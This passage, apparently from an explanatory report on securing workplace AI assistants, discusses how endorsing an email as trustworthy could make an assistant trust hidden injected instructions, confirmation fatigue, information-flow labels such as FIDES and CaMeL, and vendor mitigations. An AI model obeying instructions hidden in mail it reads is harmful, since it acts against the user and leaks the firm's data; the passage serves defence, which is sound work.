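The system needs fewer approvals partly because it asks the user about data instead of actions. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email as trustworthy once instead of approving ten steps. This is risky for Calder because Nadia's mail program doesn't display the stranger's hidden text. If she endorsed the email after reading only the visible enquiry, the software would also trust the hidden instructions. To prevent this, the endorsement request would have to show her all the text that the model will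 read.

The results also depend on people continuing to read the prompts, despite what Kolluri and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. Suppose Nadia gets 20 prompts a day and one in 10,000 comes from an attack. She would see an attack about once every 500 working days, or two years, and it would be unreasonable to expect her to notice it after approving thousands of harmless prompts.

Fewer confirmation prompts would help, and so would more informative ones. "Send this email?" gives the user almost nothing to judge, but "This reply uses the memo on the planned purchase and goes to a sender with no account" gives the user a reason to stop. Kolluri and colleagues suggest using the labels to write such prompts because an attacker can't alter the labels.

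### What products have adopted

Products have mostly adopted separate pieces of these designs. Salesforce requires confirmation for some actions and restricts which web addresses its agents can use. Google added a check on agents' actions after GeminiJack, and it lets administrators turn off whole data sources. Microsoft has published code and a tutorial for FIDES. There is little public evidence that any large workplace assistant tracks labels through a whole run as FIDES and CaMeL do.

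OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to check whom an agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds. It warns that a valid credential doesn't show which actions someone has authorised. This reasoning is close to that behind information-flow control, but the document is advice to customers and doesn't show what OpenAI's own products enforce.

Some products are moving toward asking users for approval less often. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, notes that Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, its coding tool, for several subscription plans in 2026. Auto mode lets the tool carry out many steps without asking the user about each one. This reduces confirmation fatigue, but it makes safety depend more on the model's training and the classifier that checks its actions.

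A firm like Calder, which buys its assistant, can't add labels to the vendor's software. It can turn off sources, block outside images and require approval for outgoing mail, if the product has those settings. It can also refuse to connect a new tool that would complete Willison's combination. Only Calder knows which tools it has combined, although the vendor may have tested each one separately.
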